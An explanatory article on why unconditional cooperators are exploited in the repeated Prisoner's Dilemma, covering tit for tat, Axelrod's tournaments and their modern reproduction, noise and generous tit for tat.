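# Why always-cooperative agents are exploited, and how to design robust conditional cooperation

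## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and why always cooperating fails

Conditional cooperation means cooperating only while a partner's conduct, record or results meet some test. An agent that cooperates in every round, whatever its partner does, is an unconditional cooperator, or ALLC. ALLC does well with other cooperators, but a partner can cheat it without losing anything, so cheating will spread where successful behaviour spreads. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly through a simple game called the Prisoner's Dilemma.

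The game dates from early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds of it. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to Stanford psychologists.

### The game, once and many times

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the points for the player whose choice is on the left.

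| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet this condition, since 2R = 6 and T + S = 5.

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most given the partner's choice. Defection is the best response to both cooperation (5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, where a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

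Many models use a simpler version, the donation game. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes it as a game in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the partner with a larger benefit b. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by c whatever the partner does. In the table above, it lowers the payoff by 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so that game is not a donation game, but the same reasoning applies.

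When the game is repeated, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. Suppose that after every round the two players meet again with probability w. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), which is ten when w = 0.9. The uncertainty matters because if both players knew which round was the last, neither could lose anything later by defecting in it. Both would then defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so defecting in the round before it would have no later penalty either, and the same reasoning would apply to every round back to the first.

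When the end of the game is uncertain, many outcomes are possible. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives a version of the folk theorem in which, for large enough w, any pair of payoffs that some pattern of play can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided both players get at least the mutual-defection payoff. This works because both players can follow an agreed pattern and defect permanently once the other departs from it. Departing brings a single gain but a loss in every later round, so when w is near 1 the loss is larger. The theorem allows permanent cooperation, permanent defection and lopsided arrangements in between, and it gives no reason to expect one over another. But every cooperative equilibrium requires players whose next move depends on what the partner did, whereas ALLC cooperates whatever the partner did.

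### Three strategies in one population

The damage is easiest to see in a population whose members meet at random and play the repeated game with w = 0.9. Some members play ALLC, some play ALLD, which defects in every round, and the rest play tit for tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. TFT became famous by winning political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The expected total payoffs over a whole relationship are as follows.

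| | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

The defector's 14 points consist of 5 from the first round plus 1 from each of an expected nine further rounds. TFT gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the later rounds, for a total of 9.

A strategy invades a population if it starts out rare and spreads because it earns more than the strategy most members use. In a population of ALLC everyone earns 30 and a single ALLD player earns 50, so ALLD invades. It keeps spreading because it outearns ALLC at every mixture of the two. Longer relationships increase ALLC's total loss because it loses to the same partner in every round, here ten times. One measure of this weakness is exploitability, which is how much less an agent earns against a cheating partner than it would by playing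 safe. The safe policy here is to defect, which earns 10 against ALLD. ALLC earns 0, so it gives up 10 points, while TFT gives up 1.

A population of TFT players also resists invasion by ALLD, because a lone defector earns 14 while the TFT players earn 30 with each other. A lone TFT player cannot invade a population of defectors, because it earns 9 while they earn 10. If TFT makes up a share x of the population and ALLD the rest, TFT earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and ALLD earns 14x + 10(1 − x). TFT therefore earns more when 17x > 1, which means its share must exceed 1/17, a little under 6%. For other values of w the threshold is (1 − w)/(3w − 1), which falls to about 0.5% at w = 0.99.

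TFT also has to resist invaders other than ALLD, and in 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out how likely another round has to be for it to resist all of them. Because TFT's move depends only on the partner's last move, a partner looking for the best reply has to compare only three patterns: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Always defecting does no better than always cooperating if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. Alternating does no better if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Both conditions have to hold, so TFT needs w of at least 2/3, or an expected length of at least three rounds. In the donation game both fractions reduce to c/b.

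At w = 0.9, TFT still deters defection, but by a smaller margin than the gap between 14 and 30 suggests. A partner who defects once, accepts one round of retaliation and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately. The partner then loses 3 points in the next round, which occurs with probability 0.9, so the expected loss is 2.7 points. A single defection therefore lowers the partner's expected score by only 0.7 points out of 30.

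### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

The table shows that ALLC harms others as well as itself. In a population without defectors or mistakes, ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff, because TFT never has occasion to retaliate. Selection therefore favors neither, and in any finite population the share of ALLC will rise and fall by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Let y be the share of ALLC and let TFT make up the rest. A rare defector now earns 50y + 14(1 − y), or 14 + 36y, which exceeds everyone else's 30 when y is greater than 4/9. Below that share, there are enough reciprocators to keep defection from spreading. Above it, a defector gains enough from ALLC to make up for its low payoffs against TFT, and defection spreads even though more than half the population may still be TFT. The reciprocators then lose their cooperative partners, so unconditional cooperators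 put reciprocators at risk as well as themselves.

Longer relationships barely raise the share of unconditional cooperators that an established population can contain without letting defectors invade. With these payoffs the threshold is 1 − 1/(2w), which rises from 4/9 towards 1/2 as w approaches 1. In a very long relationship, a defector gets about 1 point a round from TFT and 5 from ALLC, so if it meets the two equally often it averages about 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Longer relationships do make it much easier for TFT to establish itself among defectors.

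Crossing the 4/9 threshold does not always end cooperation. When defectors are present, TFT earns 9 from each of them and ALLC earns 0, so ALLC shrinks relative to TFT. In a large population where shares grow with payoffs, an outbreak that begins just above the threshold removes part of the ALLC share and then dies out, leaving a higher proportion of TFT. If drift has taken TFT below 1/17 of the population before the defectors arrive, TFT's share falls throughout and ALLD takes over the population. Between these cases, the result depends on the starting mixture.

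The three-strategy model is still in use. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, ran it in a population of 20 whose members tend to imitate whoever earns more. The population spent much of its time with only TFT and ALLC players, all cooperating, until drift produced enough ALLC for defectors to invade. They also warn against trusting the amount of cooperation the model predicts. Two of its three strategies are cooperative, which by itself biases the result toward cooperation when payoffs influence imitation only weakly. When they added the other strategies that react to the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but less of it. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which most modellers would leave out as silly, could become about as common as ALLD.

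Unconditional cooperators can also replace reciprocators without drift. García and Traulsen describe a model by Imhof and colleagues that slightly lowers TFT's payoff because TFT is more complex than the unconditional strategies. ALLC then gets a strictly higher payoff than TFT whenever defectors are absent, so selection replaces the reciprocators with unconditional cooperators. This model is probably more realistic, because watching a partner and remembering what it did usually takes effort, which brings no visible benefit while everyone cooperates.

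### Why no strategy is finally stable

Whether a cleverer reciprocator could close the gap depends on what "stable" means, and much of the early dispute was about that definition. Write V(i, j) for the total that strategy i earns against strategy j. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Axelrod required V(i, i) to be at least as large as V(j, i) for every rival j. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium between two players of i, and TFT meets it once w reaches 2/3. The biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy is stricter. It requires i to do strictly better against i than j does against i or, if they tie, strictly better against j than j does against itself. TFT fails this test against ALLC because all four totals are 30. TFT is only neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant outperforms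 it, but some do equally well and can drift in.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes, can be evolutionarily stable. Two copies of such a strategy always play the same sequence of moves against each other, so a mutant that differs only in how it responds to other sequences inevitably earns the same payoff as the original. The tie lasts until a third strategy appears whose moves trigger those different responses and give the mutant a higher payoff.

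Suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, is a third strategy of this kind. When it plays TFT, the two take turns defecting, and at w = 0.9 TFT scores about 23.7 points. ALLC keeps cooperating after the opening defection, so it loses only the first round and scores 27. ALLC, the mutant that looked identical to TFT, therefore does better than TFT whenever suspicious partners are present, and its share can then grow by selection.

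The same mechanism can undermine defection. Suspicious tit for tat can drift into a population of ALLD because it also defects in every round when nobody cooperates. Once it makes up enough of the population, about a tenth with the payoffs used here, a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its partner can invade, because suspicious tit for tat reciprocates its opening cooperation. García and van Veelen describe this two-step route as an indirect invasion. Since ALLC in turn lets defectors invade, the population can cycle between cooperation and defection.

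Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) went beyond hand-picked examples in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* by allowing as a mutant any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, a move attached to each, and rules for changing state after each move by the partner. Populations swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. This was much less cooperation than one would have expected from reciprocity's reputation at the time.

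García and van Veelen later showed how to check that indirect invasions drive the swings. Their simulation starts with a population of defectors, pairs individuals at random in every generation, and lets them reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. Occasional mutations add or remove a state, or change a move or a rule. For each common strategy, a program computes the best possible reply to determine whether the strategy is a Nash equilibrium against itself. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria but kept leaving them. In populations above 500, more than 80% of the departures began with a neutral mutant that made it possible for an advantageous one to invade, and at 1,000, 100% did. Because the argument applies to strategies of any complexity, they conclude that more intelligence will not end the cycles. Which mutants appear, and how often, matters more for the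 level of cooperation.

The result depends on conditions that may not hold. One is that players never make mistakes. If they always have some chance of making one, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs, so behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden gets tested. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Another condition is that partners meet at random. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports that conditional strategies can sustain high levels of cooperation with a small amount of assortment, meaning that players meet their own kind more often than by chance. In the worked example, if a player meets its own kind in one extra case out of ten, the share of ALLC that a TFT population can carry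 rises from 4/9 to just over one half. A lone TFT lineage can also invade defectors without first reaching a minimum share of the population, since it needs only one such meeting in 21.

Despite this instability, some strategies still have an advantage over others. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, concluded that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account is false, but that his main intuition, that retaliatory conditional cooperation has an advantage, is correct in one specific sense. The example also favors TFT, which displaces ALLD from any starting share above 1/17, while ALLD needs a share above 16/17 to displace TFT.

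### Detection, response and recovery

To cooperate without being exploited, an agent has to notice defection. TFT does so after one bad round, but only because in the model it sees its partner's last move without error. A population in which everyone cooperates can also lose the ability to detect defectors through drift, because selection there doesn't favour it. Some strategies avoid this problem by testing every partner at the outset. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) pitted 164 strategies against one another in pairs, in simulated populations of 2 to 14. The strategies that best resisted invasion opened with a handshake, a fixed sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. One of them, produced by an evolutionary training run, plays cooperate, cooperate, defect and goes on cooperating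 only with partners that do the same. ALLC fails this test, so it could not drift in unnoticed, but the strategy also stops cooperating with most honest strangers, because they fail the test too.

Detecting defection doesn't deter it unless the defector loses more from retaliation than it gained by defecting. At w = 0.6, TFT retaliates against every defection, but a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting still gains, because each defection brings 2 points and the expected loss from retaliation is 1.8. In the same simulations, Knight and colleagues found that strong invaders generally did not defect first but did retaliate, with varying severity, against strategies that defected.

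The remaining requirement is recovery, a way back to cooperation after a defection that was a mistake or will not be repeated. TFT is weak here because it cannot stop an echo of alternating defections. This is why it scored 23.7 points against a suspicious partner, where ALLC got 27, and a single slip between two TFT players starts the same echo. Any strategy that lets a defection pass will shorten the echo, but some partner will then lose less by defecting than the 0.7 points it would lose against TFT. The cases that follow test agents on detection, response and recovery, mostly in settings where moves go wrong, signals are misleading or the partner is adapting.

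## Axelrod's tournaments and their 2025 reproduction

Axelrod ran his two computer tournaments around 1980. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he explains that existing research gave little guidance on playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well, partly because most experiments used people who were seeing the game for the first time. He therefore asked people who had studied the game to write programs to play it.

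### The first tournament

Fourteen entries came from economists, mathematicians, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists. Axelrod added RANDOM, a program that cooperates half the time. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the payoffs from the previous section. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and ranked programs by their average points, regardless of how many partners they outscored. Over 200 rounds, two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200.

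TFT won with an average of 504. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it, and it was the simplest entry.

TFT won the tournament even though it can never outscore its partner in a game. It defects only in the round after its partner defects, so it ends a game with either as many defections as its partner or one fewer. The partner therefore finishes level with TFT or 5 points ahead. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full score table (the first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol), in which an entry called Joss beats TFT by 230 to 225. Joss plays TFT except that it defects a tenth of the time after its partner cooperates. By the table's scores, Joss outscored 12 of its 14 partners but came twelfth, with an average of 304, because its extra defections set off long runs of retaliation.

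Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, ignoring the last couple of rounds. The eight nice entries took the first eight places with average scores between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended on their scores against the other entries, mostly Downing and Graaskamp. Axelrod called these two, which finished tenth and ninth, "kingmakers".

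| Nice program | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 597 | 597 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 486 |
| Grofman | 376 | 309 | 482 |
| Shubik | 348 | 271 | 481 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 478 |
| Friedman | 307 | 207 | 473 |
| Davis | 307 | 194 | 472 |

Downing continually estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate after Downing cooperates and after Downing defects. If the two estimates are similar, Downing's own behaviour seems to make no difference, so it defects. If cooperation brings more cooperation, it cooperates. Both estimates start at one half, which makes Downing defect in the first two rounds. TFT retaliated at once and returned to cooperation as soon as Downing did, so Downing's estimates soon favoured cooperating. Friedman's entry defects forever after a single defection,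 so Downing's opening move made it defect for the rest of the game.

Nobody entered ALLC, but Axelrod's description is enough to work out how it would have scored against Downing. Downing opens by defecting, and ALLC cooperates anyway, which raises Downing's estimate of the reward for defecting. ALLC keeps cooperating, so that estimate never falls. Downing would defect in all 200 rounds, and ALLC would score zero.

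The kingmakers affected the ranking even more than is apparent from the table. Without their two columns, TFT averages about 490 points over the other 13 and drops to last among the nice programs, while Nydegger leads with about 515. One reason is that TFT got 441 points against RANDOM and Friedman's entry got 598, because TFT keeps going back to cooperation with a partner that never responds to its moves.

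### Tester and the limits of forgiveness

Axelrod sent his analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament. He received 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and added RANDOM as the 63rd. Entrants knew only that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so they could not plan to defect in the last round. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Rapoport resubmitted TFT, and it won again.

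Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that they should be nice and forgiving, while others had concluded that they could take advantage of entrants who were. David Gladstein's Tester, from the second group, defects in the first round to see how the partner reacts. If the partner ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays TFT for the rest of the game. If the partner doesn't retaliate, Tester cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every second round. Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer cooperates for one or two dozen rounds before trying an unprovoked defection, then defects more often if the partner doesn't retaliate.

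These programs exploited forgiving partners such as Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent Tit for Two Tats to prospective entrants in the first tournament as a sample program, and it would have won if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th.

Tester accounts for part of the drop. It never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. Once the alternation begins, Tester averages 4 points a round and Tit for Two Tats 1.5, exactly what ALLC would get. TFT retaliates in round two, and the two cooperate from round three on. The same program was therefore forgiving enough to win one tournament but too forgiving to come near the top of the next. Against a different field, in a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, it ranked third of 19 strategies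 on average score, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*.

The exploiters did not do well either. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th, because they lost more points against partners that retaliated than they gained from easygoing ones. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, but only one of the bottom fifteen was. Axelrod attributed TFT's success to its combination of being nice, retaliating, forgiving once the partner cooperates again, and being clear enough for a partner to see that exploiting it doesn't help. He also advised against being envious (trying to do better than one's partner) or too clever.

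### Running the second tournament again

The code for the first tournament is lost. *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, from the documentation of the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, rebuilds the entries from their published descriptions and finds that TFT typically doesn't win. The top six programs score so closely that the winner changes with the random numbers. Some of the descriptions are ambiguous, so the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals.

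The entries to the second tournament survive as Fortran code. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made this code run on modern computers with as few changes as possible and connected it to the Axelrod-Python library. They ran the tournament 25,000 times because several entries make random choices and Axelrod had played each pairing only five times.

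TFT came first in about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry (file name k42r) won about 31%. TFT was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but k42r could easily have won with different random numbers. Most of the other entries finished within a few places of their original ranks. The largest change near the top was Champion's fall from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues fixed a bug in Champion's code that could carry a count over from one match to the next, but nobody knows whether the bug affected the original scores.

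k42r mostly plays like TFT, with additions that deal with TFT's two weaknesses in the first tournament. It has ways to get out of mutual defection and out of the alternating echo. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the partner looks random or very uncooperative.

These additions brought little benefit in 1980 because the field was so cooperative. Strategies cooperated 75% of the time on average, and only about the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Entrants had read that TFT won the first tournament, so many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Knight and colleagues also added up to four newer strategies to the original field in every possible combination. TFT still won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer and between 61% and 75% of those with two, three or four.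 These figures aren't directly comparable with the 63%, because they're based on scores averaged over many more repetitions, which reduces the effect of luck. Still, they show that a few extra entrants would probably not have changed the result.

### Noise and a larger field

Larger changes did dislodge TFT. The table compares four of the fields that Knight and colleagues ran.

| Field | Average cooperation | Winner | Rank of k42r |
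|---|---|---|---|
| 63 original programs | 75% | TFT | 2 |
| The same, with 1% noise | 65% | Another original entry | 10 |
| Originals plus Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | 73% | A generous relative of TFT | 2 |
| 272 strategies | 63% | A trained strategy | 16 |

With 1% noise, a player's intended move flips once in a hundred rounds on average. That is enough to start the echoes described earlier, and TFT fell below k42r. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than the field, while TFT cooperated 70%. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

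The field of 272 combines the original programs with 209 strategies from the library. In *A new preprint* (2025), Knight writes, "Unsurprisingly, Tit For Tat did not win". Eleven of the top fifteen were trained strategies, meaning a computer search had repeatedly adjusted their rules to raise their scores. The winner used a lookup table, and others used small neural networks or finite automata. k42r was the best of the original entries.

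The leading strategies cooperated with each other but much less with lower-ranked ones. Knight and colleagues conclude that the leaders appear to exploit weaker strategies, though the low cooperation could equally be retaliation against defectors. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) report in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* that the study introducing the trained strategies recorded individual matches and found mutual cooperation with strong partners and exploitation of weak ones.

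The trained strategies also had an advantage because their designers had trained them to do well against strategies in the Axelrod-Python library, which supplied most of the 272 strategies. Their lead is good evidence that a learner can find partners to exploit among those it has practised on, but much weaker evidence about how it would do against unfamiliar ones. The lead was also not large. The winner averaged 2.80 points a round and k42r averaged 2.74, compared with 3 for steady mutual cooperation.

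Noise helped some of the old programs in this larger field. The best original entry came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that such entries were more elaborate than the friendly conditions of 1980 required, and that their extra mechanisms became useful once they faced errors and more complex partners.

### The 2015 criticism

Rapoport and colleagues object that TFT's first win depended on how Axelrod designed the tournament. They used the original score table to simulate a two-stage tournament that split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, TFT won only 11.0% of the tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0% and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

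TFT did better than this suggests. It reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but finals were usually between nice programs, whose scores differ by only a few points. In one example with three finalists, Stein and Rapoport's entry totals 1,796 points, and TFT and Nydegger total 1,795 each. The extra point comes from defecting in the last two rounds, which gives Stein and Rapoport's entry 600 points against TFT and leaves TFT with 595. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry gets the same scores against TFT. So the two programs that won most often were the two that took advantage of knowing when the game would end, which was no longer possible in the second tournament.

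A second objection is that Axelrod ranked programs by points rather than wins. Most sports tournaments count wins, and by that measure TFT comes last. Rapoport and colleagues found almost no correlation between wins and points in the first tournament (−0.10), and a clearly negative one (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with noise and 223 programs. But counting wins makes mutual defection as good as mutual cooperation, since both are draws. Axelrod wanted to know how to do well for oneself in a game where both sides can gain, and points measure that better.

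Their third point, that Axelrod used only one of many possible sets of payoffs, is harder to answer. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that TFT would not win if a lone defector gained 200 points and the other player lost 200, while mutual cooperation was worth just 1. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. Their criticism of the format is also persuasive about the kingmakers, two entries in the first tournament. A program's rank depended heavily on whether it could get those two to cooperate.

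### A revised list of winning properties

To avoid depending on any one field of strategies, Glynatsi and colleagues drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies from a pool of 195. They ran each group through four kinds of tournament: standard, with noise, with an uncertain ending, and with both. This produced 45,600 tournaments. For their main results on noise and uncertain endings, they used only tournaments where the chance of an error, or of the game ending after a given round, was at most 10%.

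No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. Trained strategies took ten of the top fifteen places in the standard ones. Strategies that their designers had built or trained for noise tended to do well elsewhere too. From the features of the winners, Glynatsi and colleagues drew up a new list of recommendations:

- Be nice when there is no noise or when games are long.
- Retaliate readily in short games, and be generous when there is noise.
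- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the field, cooperating about as often as its members do on average.

The first two keep most of Axelrod's advice but attach conditions to it. The next two contradict him.

The evidence on generosity is mixed. In a regression that controls for other features, strategies that cooperated more often after a partner had cheated them ranked worse in all four kinds of tournament, though the effect was smallest in tournaments with noise alone. The simple correlation, by contrast, is stronger in noisy tournaments (0.34) than in standard ones (0.23). Winners often cooperated about half the time after being cheated, which supports some forgiveness, but the results don't settle how much more is needed when there is noise.

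Following the advice to match the average cooperation rate does not by itself protect a program from exploitation. A program could match a 75% average by cooperating at random three times in four, and any defector could exploit it. The winners probably matched the average because they cooperated with some partners and not with others, which is harder to copy than the average itself. Glynatsi and colleagues think matching the average may explain TFT's early success, because TFT copies its partners and so cooperates about as much as they do. They explain the weakness of more tolerant versions, such as Tit for Two Tats, in the same way.

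### What a tournament can show

A program's total is the sum of its results against each entrant, so it depends on who enters. Axelrod proved that when future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best against every partner. To test TFT's win, he picked out five programs whose scores together predicted almost all of the ranking, and recalculated the tournament once for each, with that program's influence multiplied by five. He did the same for the part of the scores that the five didn't explain. TFT won five of these six variants and came second in the other, behind an entry that had originally come 49th. That entry starts by cooperating and then tests how much defection its partner will tolerate. This is good evidence that TFT's win did not depend on the exact mix of entries, but reweighting can't show how TFT would do against strategies nobody submitted.

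Axelrod also ran a simulation in which each program's share of the next generation grew with its score. Harrington's entry, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, became more common for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. It declined as those programs disappeared, and was gone by generation 1,000. By then TFT was the most common program and still growing fastest. The simulation introduced no new strategies, so it left out the drift and mutation that let defectors return.

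How two programs play against each other doesn't depend on who else enters. Tester will exploit Tit for Two Tats whenever they meet, and without noise no partner can finish more than 5 points ahead of TFT. These pairwise results are more useful than an agent's rank for judging whether it is exploitable. But the 5-point limit depends on every retaliation going through, and a single error can turn an intended defection into cooperation.

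## Forgiving a mistaken defection

Players who intend to cooperate sometimes defect by accident. In the simplest kind of noise, an execution error, a player makes the wrong move. Both players see the move, but the partner doesn't know whether it was deliberate.

### How one mistake becomes a cycle

Suppose Ann and Ben both play TFT, and Ann defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
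|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

Ben retaliates for the mistake in round 4, and Ann retaliates for Ben's retaliation in round 5. They keep alternating this way, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and only another mistake can end the cycle. For example, in round 7, Ann is due to defect and Ben to cooperate. If Ann cooperates by mistake, both go back to steady cooperation. If Ben defects by mistake, both defect in every round until a further mistake restarts the alternation.

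These two mistakes are equally likely, so over a very long game the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half alternating. The average is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. Making errors rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the cycle then starts less often but also ends less often. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces TFT's performance. Short games are less affected, since most end before anyone makes a mistake.

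*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports an equally abrupt change in evolving populations. Among strategies that react to the partner's last move without randomizing, repeated interaction strongly favours cooperation when nobody makes errors, but gives it no advantage once any errors occur. The advantage shrinks gradually with more frequent errors if strategies randomize.

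### Generous tit for tat

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, and he showed that a player can do this without risking exploitation. Generous tit for tat (GTFT) always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. Setting q = 0 gives TFT, and q = 1 gives ALLC. Each defection in the echo is forgiven with probability q, so one mistake leads to (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine when q = 0.1 and two when q = 1/3.

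The limit on q comes from two ways of exploiting GTFT. A partner can defect once and then cooperate again, which gains T − R immediately. In the next round GTFT retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation costs the partner R − S. The defection doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Alternatively, the partner can defect in every round, getting T when GTFT forgives and P when it doesn't. This is no better than steady cooperation if

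qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Both conditions have to hold, so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the payoffs used here, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so GTFT can safely forgive at most one defection in three. At q = 0.4, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.1 points a round, more than the 3 from cooperating, while GTFT averages only 2.1. Above q = 0.6, the partner scores even more by always defecting than by alternating. The formula also assumes a very long game. At w = 0.9, the game may end before GTFT retaliates, and the limit falls from 0.33 to about 0.26.

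In the donation game both limits equal 1 − c/b. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves a more general result for games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to both payoffs. If a strategy reacts only to its partner's last move, no partner can do better against it than the best partner that repeats a single move. In a donation game it is therefore enough to test GTFT against ALLC and ALLD. Those two tests are not enough for the payoffs in the table above. They would allow q to be set at 1/2, and an alternating partner would then average 3.25 points.

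### False alarms and missed defections

GTFT can't tell whether a partner meant to defect, so it can retaliate against a partner who meant to cooperate (a false alarm) or forgive one who meant to defect (a missed defection). Changing q makes one error less common and the other more common. The next table shows the effect of q in a very long game. The second column assumes that 1% of moves go wrong, and the last two ignore errors.

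| Forgiveness q | Average with a copy of itself | Partner's net loss from one deliberate defection | Points a round against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 2.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.95 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 (ALLC) | 2.99 | −2.0 | 0 |

A low rate of forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers 0.66 of the 0.75 points that TFT loses to noise, and the partner still loses 0.7 points by defecting deliberately. Raising the rate to 1/3 adds only 0.06 points and removes the rest of the deterrent. This highest safe rate is therefore a poor choice for an agent unsure of its partner's payoffs, because a slight misjudgment makes defection profitable. It also leaves GTFT a third of a point a round worse off against ALLD than its safe policy of defecting.

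Forgiveness helps more when errors are frequent. If one move in ten goes wrong, raising q from 0.1 to 1/3 adds about 0.22 points instead of 0.06. But the safe limit is also lower, because errors cause some retaliation to fail.

The costs of the two errors matter as well as their frequency. *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) applies similar reasoning to people who don't know whether they will meet someone again. In its simulations, generosity in one-time encounters was a by-product of balancing the costs of the two possible mistakes.

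### Where learning and evolution set the rate

GTFT became well known through Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulations. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) reports that the simulated populations usually ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally, though, TFT spread and made room for GTFT, which then resisted defectors.

Wolfe and Plotkin found a similar sequence among agents that learn instead of imitating each other. They simulated 2,500 agents playing a donation game with b = 2c, where the limit on forgiveness is 1/2. Each agent repeatedly adjusted its chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection in whichever direction most improved its own payoff. All the agents soon stopped forgiving. When they all learned at the same rate, the population then moved to ALLD. When the rates varied enough, slow learners were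 still reciprocating strongly when forgiveness disappeared, and the population moved to TFT and then to GTFT, with forgiveness just below 1/2.

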